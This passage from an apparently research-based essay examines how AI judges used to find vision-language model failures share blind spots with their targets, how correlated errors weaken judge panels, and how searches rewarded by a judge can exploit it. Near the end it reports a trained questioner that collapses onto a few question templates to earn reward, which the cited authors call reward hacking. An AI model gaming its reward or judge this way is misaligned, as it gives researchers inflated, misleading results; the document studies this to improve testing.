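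MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a collection of captions. It discards pairs whose similarity is 0.7 or higher according to DistilRoBERTa, an encoder trained only on text, and keeps the 150 remaining pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. GPT-4 then describes the patterns in these pairs, such as ignored negation, and writes new pairs for each pattern. Without the original 150 pairs, GPT-4 named only two of the 14 patterns.

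Tong and colleagues counted a new pair as a success if its CLIP similarity was above 0.88, to avoid generating pictures for every pair. All 82 pairs about negation passed, but only one of 82 about words with two meanings did, so some of GPT-4's descriptions were much better than others.

A similarity above 0.88 is only a proxy for a wrong picture. Tong and colleagues chose the threshold after comparing similarity with human labels. Around 0.88, about 65% of pairs had produced at least one wrong picture, so roughly a third of the pairs that just passed had produced none. The share of failures generally rose with similarity.

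For the human labels, four image generators made pictures for 100 pairs of prompts from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline that differed only in starting from random pairs of captions. Two authors looked at each picture beside both prompts, without knowing which system had produced the pair, and decided which prompt it matched, if either. They found failures in 80% of MultiMon's pairs and about 20% of the baseline's. They also judged that about 9% of MultiMon's prompts were in pairs that described the same picture, so a few of the failures may not be real, but far too few to explain the difference.

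Sharing CLIP with the target is an advantage here, because MultiMon detects failures by finding texts with different meanings that CLIP gives similar vectors. But it finds only pairs that the second encoder, DistilRoBERTa, separates. If DistilRoBERTa also gave "few cups" and "many cups" similar vectors, MultiMon would discard the pair as synonymous.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applied the idea to images. Its second encoder was DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 according to CLIP and below 0.6 according to DINOv2. They identified what differed within the pairs and wrote simple questions about it, such as which way a dog was facing. The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly.

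People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people.

The researchers also sorted the questions into nine kinds, such as counting, orientation and text. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to do badly on the same kinds of question as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. With only nine kinds, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.93. Counting and orientation might also be hard for models with unrelated encoders, so the correlation is only weak evidence that the two models inherited CLIP's weaknesses.

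Larger encoders of the same type did somewhat better. On a simplified version of the test, OpenAI's original CLIP models matched 19% to 20% of pairs correctly, SigLIP 37% to 38%, and the best of the ten models 39%. More data and larger networks helped mainly with two of the nine kinds, colour and the state of an object. The other seven remained difficult for all ten models.

MMVP is still in use. *ESC* (2026), for example, reports accuracy on it both by pair and by single question. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a best score of 86.3%. If that figure counts single questions, the score by pair would be between 72.6% and 86.3%, depending on how many wrong answers share a pair. Either way, the best models are much better than GPT-4V was, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether their encoders improved or the models learned to use them better.

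Part of the improvement was possible without changing the encoder. On MMVP pairs that Li and colleagues had converted into a matching task, CLIP's similarity score passed 14.0%, LLaVA-1.5 passed 36.0%, and a model that combined the same frozen encoder with a Llama 3 language model passed 50.0%. The MMVP pairs were chosen because CLIP's summary vectors for them were nearly the same, but the encoder's other vectors evidently still contained some of the differences.

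### Which blind spots survive training

If errors pass from an encoder to the models built on it, those models should do badly on images the encoder misclassifies. Geigle and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the same three vision-language models. On images the matching CLIP-type model misclassified, all three scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

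This result doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because the researchers didn't test a model with a different encoder on the same images. Some photographs are blurred or mislabelled, and any model would struggle with them. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found weaker inheritance of errors. Where an encoder's own classifier did badly, LLaVA models built on that encoder often did substantially better, in some cases by more than 20%, so they must have correctly named many images that the classifier got wrong.

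A judge can also inherit the target's weakness without repeating its wrong answers. If both guess independently among four options, they will disagree 75% of the time, whether the target is right or wrong. A judge that flags every disagreement would catch most of these errors, but its flags would give no information about which answers are wrong.

In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) located encoder blind spots more directly. They showed models a grid of coloured squares and asked for the colour of each cell as a matrix of numbers. To see what the encoder had preserved, they also trained a *probe*, a small network that predicts the grid from the encoder's vectors alone. With three colours, random guessing gets a third of the cells right on average.

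The probes had fixed blind spots, areas of the image where accuracy was low whatever the grid size. To find the source, the researchers compared each encoder before multimodal training with its adjusted version in the finished vision-language model. The table shows the share of cells that the probes identified correctly.

| Encoder and model | 48 × 48 grid, original | After training | 64 × 64 grid, original | After training |
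|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 (400M) in Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.9% | 72.3% | 47.2% | 54.8% |
| InternViT (300M) in InternVL3.5-8B | 70.9% | 98.8% | 56.2% | 69.3% |
| InternViT (6B) in InternVL3.5-38B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 68.0% | 73.3% |

Training improved the encoders and removed some of their blind spots, but many remained. In Qwen3-VL-8B, several were in much the same positions as in the original SigLIP 2 encoder.

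Choosing a larger model affected blind spots differently in the two families. The 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3-VL use a 300-million-parameter SigLIP 2 encoder, and the 8B and 32B versions use a 400-million-parameter one. Both encoders have the same main blind spots, and the larger one has four more along the top and bottom edges. In InternVL3.5, models up to 14B use a small encoder that its developers trained to imitate the 6-billion-parameter encoder in the 38B model. Even so, the two encoders have different blind spots, and these already differed before multimodal training.

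If a search for errors in Qwen3-VL-8B uses the larger Qwen3-VL-32B as its verifier, the judge has the same type of encoder as the target and much the same blind spots. InternVL3.5-14B and InternVL3.5-38B have different encoders, even though they are in the same family.

These blind spots probably matter little for most questions about photographs. The images were 512 pixels wide, so a cell in the 48 × 48 grid was about 11 pixels across. On 32 × 32 grids, where cells were 16 pixels across, the probes recovered every cell from all three trained encoders in the table. The inherited blind spots are more likely to matter for small print, dense tables and distant objects. Natural images might also reveal others that coloured grids don't.

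### Errors that the encoder doesn't explain

The complete models did far worse than their encoders. Qwen3-VL-8B identified only 35% of the cells in a 12 × 12 grid, barely better than guessing, although a probe could read much denser grids from its encoder. Qwen3-VL-32B, which has the same type of encoder, identified 62%, so a judge can share the target's encoder and still read an image much better. A better encoder doesn't guarantee better reading. InternVL3.5-38B has a better encoder than InternVL3.5-14B, but its accuracy on this grid was 40%, compared with 46% for the 14B model.

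Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often this happens with real photographs. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 images. For each wrong answer, they looked for evidence of the object and its correct attribute in the vectors the language model computed for the image. The question comes after the image in the input, so it can't have influenced these vectors.

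The probe translates each vector into a ranking of words. If a model says that a red traffic light is green, but "red" ranks above the other colours for the part of the image that shows the light, the model had probably encoded the evidence. By this measure, LLaVA had encoded the necessary evidence but failed to use it in 84.4% of its errors, and Qwen in 70.0%.

The probe can be wrong, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let *u* be the true share of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence, and *a* the share in which the probe finds none. The researchers then cover the object with visual noise, which weakens the evidence, and call the share in which the probe now finds none *b*. They assume that when evidence is truly missing, the probe reports this at least as often as it does after the noise. The errors with truly missing evidence make up a share 1 − *u*, so *a*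 must be at least *b*(1 − *u*), which gives

u ≥ 1 − a / b.

For LLaVA, *a* is 15.6%, and the reported bound of 77.5% implies that *b* is about 69%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%. Both bounds depend on the assumption about noise, which the researchers can't check directly because nobody can observe whether evidence is truly missing.

If the estimates are right, a judge with the same encoder has the evidence it needs to catch most of these errors, but it may fail to use that evidence, as the target did. Veikherman and colleagues increased the models' attention to the object in question, which corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the errors with evidence remained, even though the intervention used the object's known location.

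The attributes tested, colour, material and shape, may also be unusually easy for the encoder. CLIP-type encoders handle colour better than orientation or counting, so missing evidence could account for a larger share of errors about which way a dog is facing or how many chairs are around a table. For the tested attributes, the results suggest that changing the judge's language model or its training could help more than replacing its encoder.

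### When a different encoder makes the same mistakes

A different encoder may have the same blind spots. Tong and colleagues took 27 prompts that had exposed failures in CLIP-based image generators and gave them to two systems with other text encoders. DeepFloyd, which uses T5, failed on 70.8% of them, and DALL-E 3, whose encoder is undisclosed, failed on 69.3%.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Neither corresponds to a whole number of the 27 prompts, so they may average several pictures or ratings per prompt. The prompts came from the figures of an earlier version of the paper, where they had served as striking examples, and there were no ordinary prompts for comparison. Some may also have failed for reasons unrelated to the encoder, since a generator given a clear request for "a birthday cake with 7 candles" can still draw eight.

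Tong and colleagues also ran the whole MultiMon search with T5 in place of CLIP. They found eight kinds of failure, two of which they considered unique to T5: confusion over pronouns and over times of day, such as sunrise and midnight. The other six overlap with CLIP's, which would make sense if both encoders learned from text in which the relevant distinctions rarely mattered. A judge with a different encoder can therefore still make errors that correlate with the target's.

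A second encoder is still useful for choosing which accepted answers a person should review. The tester looks for pairs of images that the target's encoder treats as nearly the same but the second encoder treats as different, and asks the target the same question about both images. If the target gives the same answer for both, a person checks whether the relevant detail is the same. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) used a similar method to find test cases for models with CLIP encoders. It looked for pairs of COCO images with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.9 and a DINOv2 similarity of at most 0.55, and selected the 200 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity.

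Many of the pairs found this way will be harmless. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) points out that two images with different labels may share enough other content to justify a high similarity. Two photographs of dining rooms can be very similar even if one has four chairs and the other five. The second encoder might also respond to a difference that is irrelevant to the question, such as the wallpaper. The comparison only finds pairs worth checking, and a person or a better judge still has to decide whether the answer is wrong.

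### The experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to vary only whether the judge and the target share an encoder. Existing comparisons also change the language model, the training data or the difficulty of the images, and most of them test models answering questions rather than judging answers.

A suitable experiment would need two targets and two judges. One target and one judge would use encoder A, say CLIP, and the others encoder B, say SigLIP. Both targets would use the same language model and both judges another, and all four would train on the same data. People would label the targets' answers to one set of questions, and each judge would then check both targets. In an invented example, the judges' miss rates might be:

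| | Errors by the CLIP target | Errors by the SigLIP target |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP judge | 40% | 32% |
| SigLIP judge | 25% | 27% |

On the CLIP target alone, replacing the CLIP judge with the SigLIP judge lowers the miss rate by 15 points. But the SigLIP judge also misses fewer of the SigLIP target's errors, so part of the improvement comes from its being a better judge. If m(A, B) is the miss rate of the judge with encoder A on the target with encoder B, the effect of sharing an encoder is

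½ [m(A, A) + m(B, B) − m(A, B) − m(B, A)].

Here the effect of sharing an encoder is ½ (40 + 27 − 32 − 25), or 5 points, and the other 10 points are due to the better judge. With 500 labelled errors from each target, the standard error would be about 2 points, small enough to detect an effect of this size but not a much smaller one.

The researchers would have to make the same calculation for false alarms, because a judge that can't tell two images apart may reject both answers instead of accepting both. They would also need to repeat the experiment with both frozen and trainable encoders, since multimodal training removes some blind spots. The questions would need to cover orientation and counting as well as colour.

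Many of the models needed to measure the effect of a shared encoder already exist. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* used six LLaVA models that combine two encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, with three language models, and Yang, Tang and colleagues' 210 systems cover 70 encoders. Those studies tested how well the models answer questions or classify images. Researchers would still have to make some of the models check the others' answers and have people label the errors.

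## Panels of judges

A tester who doesn't know which judge shares the target's blind spots can run several judges and take the majority verdict. The argument for doing so comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

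Suppose a tester uses three judges like the one in the earlier searches, each with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, and the judges err independently. A majority vote misses an error only if at least two judges miss it, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. The majority wrongly flags only 0.7% of correct outputs. In the search where 2% of 100,000 outputs are wrong, the panel would flag about 1,790 real errors and 710 correct outputs, for a precision of 72%, compared with 25% for a single judge.

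Judges are independent here if, once we know whether an answer is right or wrong, one judge's verdict gives no information about another's. A photograph with a half-hidden chair violates this condition, because if one judge overlooks the chair, the others probably will too.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose that k judges each err at rate e, and that r is the average error correlation between pairs of them. The share of the panel that errs on an item then has a variance of e(1 − e)(1 + (k − 1)r) / k. For n independent judges, the variance would be e(1 − e) / n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

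n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation (r) of 0.391 between nine text judges from seven model families. The effective number of judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the nine provide about as much information as two independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

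Asking one judge several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had text judges vote repeatedly on the same pairs of answers. The error correlation between votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes provide only as much information as 1.04 independent votes.

The effective number describes how much the panel's average vote varies by chance. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it doesn't predict how often the majority is right. How often the majority is right also depends on how accurate the judges are and which of them err together.

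### Seventeen vision-language models

Bugaud tested voting with 17 vision-language models from eight families. The models answered questions from VQAv2 (general questions about photographs), TextVQA (text in images) and GQA (objects and their relations). On VQAv2, the average error correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families, so models from different families also shared many errors.

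Bugaud puts the effective number of voters at 2.5 to 3.6, depending on the benchmark. That range comes from a different measure, the participation ratio, which equals k / (1 + (k − 1)r²) when all the correlations are the same. Because r² is smaller than r, this measure gives a higher result than the formula above, which would give only about 1.6 to 2.0 votes for the 17 models.

The table compares the best single model with several ways of voting. In the weighted vote, a model with accuracy p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), so more accurate models count more.

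| Method | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29% | 82.88% | 64.25% |
| Weighted vote of all 17 | 86.70% | 85.87% | 64.02% |
| Weighted vote, one model per family | 86.63% | 85.13% | 64.02% |
| Vote within families, then across them | 86.57% | 85.27% | 64.18% |
| Weighted vote, adjusted for family size and quality | 86.87% | 86.07% | 64.33% |

Voting raised the score by three points on TextVQA but made little difference on VQAv2 and GQA. On VQAv2, it gained about 2.2 points on questions that the best model got wrong, but lost about 2.0 points on questions where the best model was right and the majority was wrong. These last questions, which Bugaud calls *misleading*, made up 2.5% of VQAv2, 1.5% of TextVQA and 6.5% of GQA.

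### Giving each family one vote

Five of the 17 models belonged to the Qwen2.5-VL family. In a simple vote, a mistake shared by all five would get five votes. To correct for this, Bugaud has the models in each family vote among themselves first. Each family then casts one vote, weighted by its accuracy.

Suppose five models from one family count four chairs, and one model from each of four other families counts five. "Four" wins 5–4 if each model gets one vote, but "five" wins 4–1 if each family gets one vote.

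Family voting answered 18% to 26% of the misleading questions correctly, depending on the benchmark. This is an improvement over the simple majority, which gets all of them wrong by definition. Family voting still got most of them wrong, evidently because the errors extended across families.

The method also lowered accuracy on the 48% of VQAv2 questions where both the best model and the majority were right, from 91.7% with the weighted vote to 90.2%, which cancelled the gain on misleading questions. It did worst on TextVQA, where two of the weakest models were right less than half the time and the Qwen2.5-VL models were among the best at reading text. Reducing five good models to one vote gave the weak ones more influence.

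A milder correction avoided this problem. It divides each model's weight by its family's size raised to the power 0.4, then multiplies the result by the accuracy of the family's best member. The division roughly halves the combined weight of five models from one family, instead of cutting it to a single vote. This correction improved on the ordinary weighted vote on all three benchmarks, but by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. A classifier trained on labelled questions to choose among the candidate answers gained more, including 2.45 points on GQA.

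All these models answered questions rather than judging another model's answers, so the results apply most directly to panels like the one in Qi and Wang's audit, where each judge answers from the image and software compares the answers. Judges that read the target's answer might make more correlated errors, because the same fluent wording could mislead all of them.

### A panel against its best member

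In three tests, Kohli's judges classified short texts, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people labeled each item in these tests. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two responses. Kohli also simulated how accurate the judges' majority vote would have been if they had the same error rates but erred independently on items of similar difficulty.

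| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel in every test. But the best judge wasn't the same in every test, and identifying it requires labelled examples. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random.

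Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three most highly correlated pairs on MNLI all combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.94.

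Unanimous verdicts were weaker evidence than they would be from independent judges, who would almost never all give the same wrong answer. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of these. The 29 unanimous mistakes were about a tenth of the panel's errors, and a tester who has people review only disputed verdicts would miss them. Some may be due to ambiguous items, since a third of the sample was items on which people disagreed most. However, the effective number of independent judges was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

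More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes without using labels. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, worse than a simple majority vote. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

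### When votes pass for separate evidence

Correlated errors can also affect a comparison between two models. If ten judges compare the models' answers on 100 images, they produce 1,000 votes, but the votes on each image largely depend on the same visual details. A statistical test that treats the votes as 1,000 independent observations will overstate the evidence.

Hossain and colleagues measured this effect with five open-weight text models, each given two prompts, for a total of ten judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so their ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. A test that treats the votes as independent understates the variance of the average vote by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.206 = 2.85.

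The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 100 response pairs and compared a test that counts each vote with one that counts each pair once. In one category of questions, the vote-counting test gave a statistically significant result in 79% of samples, and the pair-counting test did so in 52%. Only the vote-counting test gave a significant result in 28% of samples in that category, 22% in another, and at most 2% in two others.

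One response in each pair was better according to the reference labels, so these extra results weren't false discoveries. But when two models are equally good, a test that understates the variance by a factor of 2.85 will falsely report a significant difference about 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A tester can avoid this by averaging the votes on each image and treating each image as one observation.

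Hossain and colleagues also compared panels of different strength on 400 pairs from RewardBench:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

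The panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate, so that number alone isn't enough to choose a panel. The most accurate panel's three judges came from different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Adding the weaker open-weight judges to the six stronger ones doubled the number of effective votes, because the two groups' errors were nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). This raised the majority vote's accuracy by 1.5 points, which could be chance on 400 pairs. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the same addition raised it by 4 points.

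### Panels that helped

Koyama and colleagues built a panel called Pomms to reduce judges' preference for their own captions. An algorithm adds judges one at a time, and a simple regression sets their weights to match human ratings of about 26,000 captions. The version they examined most closely combines GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2.

Judging alone, these five models favoured their own captions by 1.05 to 3.03 standard deviations. The panel's values for the same models' captions ranged from −0.90 to 0.67. The lowest value was for LLaVA-OneVision, so the panel replaced that model's self-preference with a bias against it. Koyama and colleagues selected this version because its self-preference score was closest to zero, so the improvement may look somewhat larger than it would be on new models.

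The panel's ratings matched human ratings about as closely as GPT-4o's did. On one set of captions, the rank correlation was 0.564 for the panel and 0.561 for GPT-4o alone. On another, it was 0.590 for the panel and 0.615 for GPT-4o. A panel of only GPT-4o, InternVL and Eagle reached 0.627 on that second set, and its self-preference score was 0.45, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o.

A panel also helped in a task closer to searching for failures. The SHROOM-Visions competition asked teams to mark the exact words in vision-language models' responses that the image doesn't support (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*). In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) used five judges built on Gemma 4, Mistral-Small and two Qwen models. They trained four of them on different sets of human-labelled responses to make their errors less alike,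 and gave the fifth, a second Gemma 4 judge, only a few examples.

The panel marked text when at least two judges flagged it. Its scores correlated with the human annotations at 0.46 to 0.54, depending on the language, compared with 0.43 to 0.52 for the best single judge in each language. Part of this gain comes from averaging, which gave the panel many more levels of confidence than the three available to each judge. But the text the panel marked also overlapped more with the text the annotators marked, and this measure ignores confidence. The system ranked first in three of the four languages.

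Requiring three votes instead of two lowered both measures. In a failure search, requiring a strict majority discards any error that only a minority of judges can detect. Requiring fewer votes catches more of these errors but raises more false alarms.

Even when two of the five judges' votes were enough to flag text, the panel left out most of what the annotators had marked. By Ehsan and colleagues' counts, about 45% of the annotators' marks fell on text that no judge had flagged, and another 26% on text that only one had flagged. Many of those marks are doubtful, since usually only one of the three annotators had made them.

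### Why a shared blind spot survives the vote

Averaging several judges' scores reduces the effect of one judge's preference for a model, but not of an error that all the judges share. If one of five equally weighted judges favours a model and scores its caption 10 points too high, the average is only 2 points too high. But if all five mistake a pile of wood for beehives, and so score a caption that makes the same mistake 10 points too high, the average is also 10 points too high.

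Unlike Pomms's low self-preference scores, the comparison with human ratings could reveal such an error, and in that comparison the panel was hardly better than GPT-4o alone.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) make the general argument that as a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, not 100%. Jurors all hear the same evidence, and it can mislead even a perfect juror, for example if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. So even if their votes are independent given the evidence, they aren't independent given the truth.

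A caption can serve as this evidence. Suppose nine language models read the same captions, which are misleading for 10% of the answers, and each model reaches the conclusion the caption supports 90% of the time. Each model is then right 82% of the time. A majority of the nine is right 89.9% of the time, and no larger panel could exceed 90%. A majority of nine independent judges, each with 82% accuracy, would be right 98.8% of the time.

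The error correlation in this example is 0.39, so the effective number of independent judges is 2.18, as in Kohli's panel. One in ten unanimous verdicts is wrong, which is also close to what Kohli found. Voting removes nearly all the mistakes individual models make when reading the captions, but none of the mistakes that come from the captions themselves.

The same limit applies when judges receive the same video frames or use encoders that lose the same detail. By Dietrich and List's argument, a tester would gain more from giving the judges different evidence than from adding judges. For instance, to check a chair count, the tester could give one judge the whole photograph, another an enlarged view of the table, and a third the boxes drawn by an object detector.

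## Judges as the reward in automated searches for failures

Some automated searches train the model that writes the questions by rewarding it for each failure the judge reports. The reward is the same whether the target model was wrong or the judge rejected a correct answer, so training favours questions that cause either mistake.

An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a search can ask four kinds of question about dining rooms. The average reward for each kind is the share of answers that the judge flags:

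| Question | Target's error rate | Judge's recall | Judge's false alarm rate | Average reward | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chairs in plain view | 5% | 80% | 5% | 0.09 | 46% |
| Which chair is nearer | 40% | 80% | 5% | 0.35 | 91% |
| Counting chairs in a room with mirrors | 5% | 80% | 60% | 0.61 | 7% |
| Counting chairs half hidden by a table | 50% | 10% | 5% | 0.08 | 67% |

If the search starts with equal numbers of each kind of question, the judge flags 28% of the answers and the target is wrong on 25%. A search that follows the reward will end up asking only about rooms with mirrors, where the judge flags 61% of the answers but the target is wrong on only 5%. The judge's precision falls from 40% to 7%. The search also stops asking about half-hidden chairs, where the target is wrong most often, because the judge misses nine in ten of those errors.

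A judge that errs at the same rates on every kind of question does much less harm. The average reward is then the false alarm rate plus J × p, where J is Youden's J and p is the target's error rate. As long as J is positive, the kinds of question the target most often gets wrong still get the highest average reward, so false alarms slow the search but don't steer it toward easier ones.

Research on training text models supports this distinction. There, a verifier rewards a model for correct answers, for example to mathematics problems. Some studies conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough and others that its errors ruin training, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026) finds that considering the type of error reconciles most of these results. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that earlier experiments usually simulated a faulty verifier by flipping verdicts at random. It finds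 that systematic errors could delay training, stall it at a poor level or make it collapse, and that the verifier's average error rates before training could not alone predict whether it was reliable enough.

Qi and Wang's audit showed that selecting failures raises the share of wrong labels even without any training. Their three judges confirmed the stored labels for 88.7% of the question pairs that the target had apparently answered correctly, but for only 45.6% of those it had apparently failed. The judges' own mistakes account for part of this gap.

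### Training a model to find failures

In April 2026, Jain and colleagues published a search that rewards a questioner in this way. The questioner is a small vision-language model that writes questions about 1,000 COCO photographs, and the judge is Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking. Only the questioner changes during training. At each step it writes several sets of questions, and the training algorithm makes the sets with above-average rewards more likely.

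The reward for a question is

reward = a × (semantic novelty + template novelty) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V).

V is 1 if the judge labels the question valid, C is 1 if it labels the answer correct, and a and b are constants. Semantic novelty is higher when the question differs in meaning from earlier questions that the target failed about the same image. Template novelty is 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of earlier questions with the same first two words, such as "How many".

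The judge supplies both V and C, so the search can earn a reward in two ways without finding a failure. The judge can reject a correct answer, or it can accept a question with no clear answer, such as how many people are on a bus with dark windows, and then reject whatever the target says.

If the judge tends to miss errors by other Qwen models, the search gets no reward for some of the target's failures and moves away from them.

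With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and target, Gemini 3 Flash, which scored the final results, counted failures on 32.2% of the valid questions before training and 47.6% after. Two simpler methods gave lower rates than this training, 37.0% for fine-tuning the questioner on questions from existing failure benchmarks and 38.4% for repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own successful questions.

Using Gemini as a separate evaluator guards against some of the Qwen judge's mistakes. If the questioner had learned only to trigger false alarms peculiar to the Qwen judge, Gemini would have accepted most of those answers, and the failure rate it measured would hardly have risen. But Gemini can't filter out false alarms that both judges raise, and it can't restore questions that the questioner stopped asking because the Qwen judge missed the errors in the answers. A tester can estimate how far a search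 has exploited its judge by comparing the two judges' failure rates on the same questions throughout training and watching for a growing gap.

### What 75% agreement could mean

People agreed with Gemini on 80% of 2,000 verdicts about whether a question was valid, and on 75% of 1,200 verdicts about whether the target had failed. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled each example. Jain and colleagues conclude that Gemini is a reliable proxy for human judgment, but 25% disagreement on the second kind of verdict is high when the reported failure rates are 32% and 48%.

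The main text doesn't divide the disagreements into missed errors and false alarms, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose Gemini's recall and specificity are both 0.75, which gives 75% agreement whatever the target's error rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives these true failure rates:

after training: (0.476 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.45

before training: (0.322 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.14

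Precision would be 34% before training and 71% after. On these assumptions, training tripled the true failure rate, a larger increase than the measured one.

These error rates can't hold in every experiment. A judge with 75% recall and a 25% false alarm rate flags at least 25% of the answers, however good the target is. But with Qwen3-VL-8B as the target, Gemini flagged only 23.7% of the answers to questions from the repeatedly fine-tuned questioner, so its false alarm rate must have been lower there.

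The agreement figure also limits the possible range of the true failure rate, without any assumption about recall. If people disagreed with 25% of the verdicts on the trained questioner's questions, the true rate would be between 22.6% (if every disagreement was a false alarm) and 72.6% (if every disagreement was a missed error). The same reasoning gives a range of 7.2% to 57.2% for the untrained questioner.

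Because these ranges overlap, 75% agreement alone isn't enough to show that training changed the true failure rate. The true rate would be 32% both times if half the disagreements were false alarms before training and about four-fifths were afterwards. A search that exploits its judge could increase the share of false alarms in this way, although here Gemini would have to raise the same false alarms as the Qwen judge that provided the reward.

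The failure rate is also uncertain because it covers only the questions that Gemini accepted as valid, which were 83.4% of the trained questioner's questions. If all the disagreements about validity were bad questions that Gemini accepted, they would make up 24% of the accepted questions.

Some of the disagreements may be the workers' mistakes. The questions became more complicated during training. One asked about a traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Workers who label many such questions quickly will get some wrong. If so, Gemini's true accuracy is higher than 75%.

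### When the search repeats one kind of question

Jain and colleagues also removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. The table gives Gemini's failure rate, the entropy of the questions' first two words (higher means more varied), and the number of visual skills the questions tested.

| Questioner | Failure rate | Variety of openings | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2% | 0.30 | 109 |
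| Trained without novelty rewards | 66.7% | 0.16 | 105 |
| Trained with semantic novelty only | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
| Trained with both novelty rewards | 47.6% | 0.53 | 131 |

The highest failure rate came from a questioner that had collapsed onto a few templates, such as "How many". Jain and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, or earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. There was also a loophole when template novelty depended only on the first word. The questioner varied that word but kept the rest of the question much the same, and the failure rate was 64.0%.

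Their explanation is that the questioner kept exploiting a weakness it had already found. That is plausible, because small vision-language models count badly, but judge errors could also have contributed. When the questions are of many kinds, a judge's high false alarm rate on one kind has a limited effect on the average. Once most of the questions are of that kind, the judge's error rates on it largely determine the result.

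Suppose Gemini caught 80% of wrong counts in crowded scenes but rejected half of the correct ones. A measured failure rate of 66.7% would then correspond to a true rate of 56%, and a third of the reported failures would be false. No published result tests this possibility. A person could check it by counting the objects in a hundred of the photographs, which would take less than an hour.

The novelty rewards limit how much the search can earn from one template, but they don't make the judge's verdicts more accurate. If the judge raises false alarms on twenty templates, a varied search can still find all twenty.

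Qi and Wang found regular wording in failures even without a trained questioner. They trained classifiers on only the text of the questions that their target model had failed. On new failures, these classifiers answered both questions in a pair correctly 73.2% of the time. A questioner trained on a reward could also learn such patterns without using the image much.

### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

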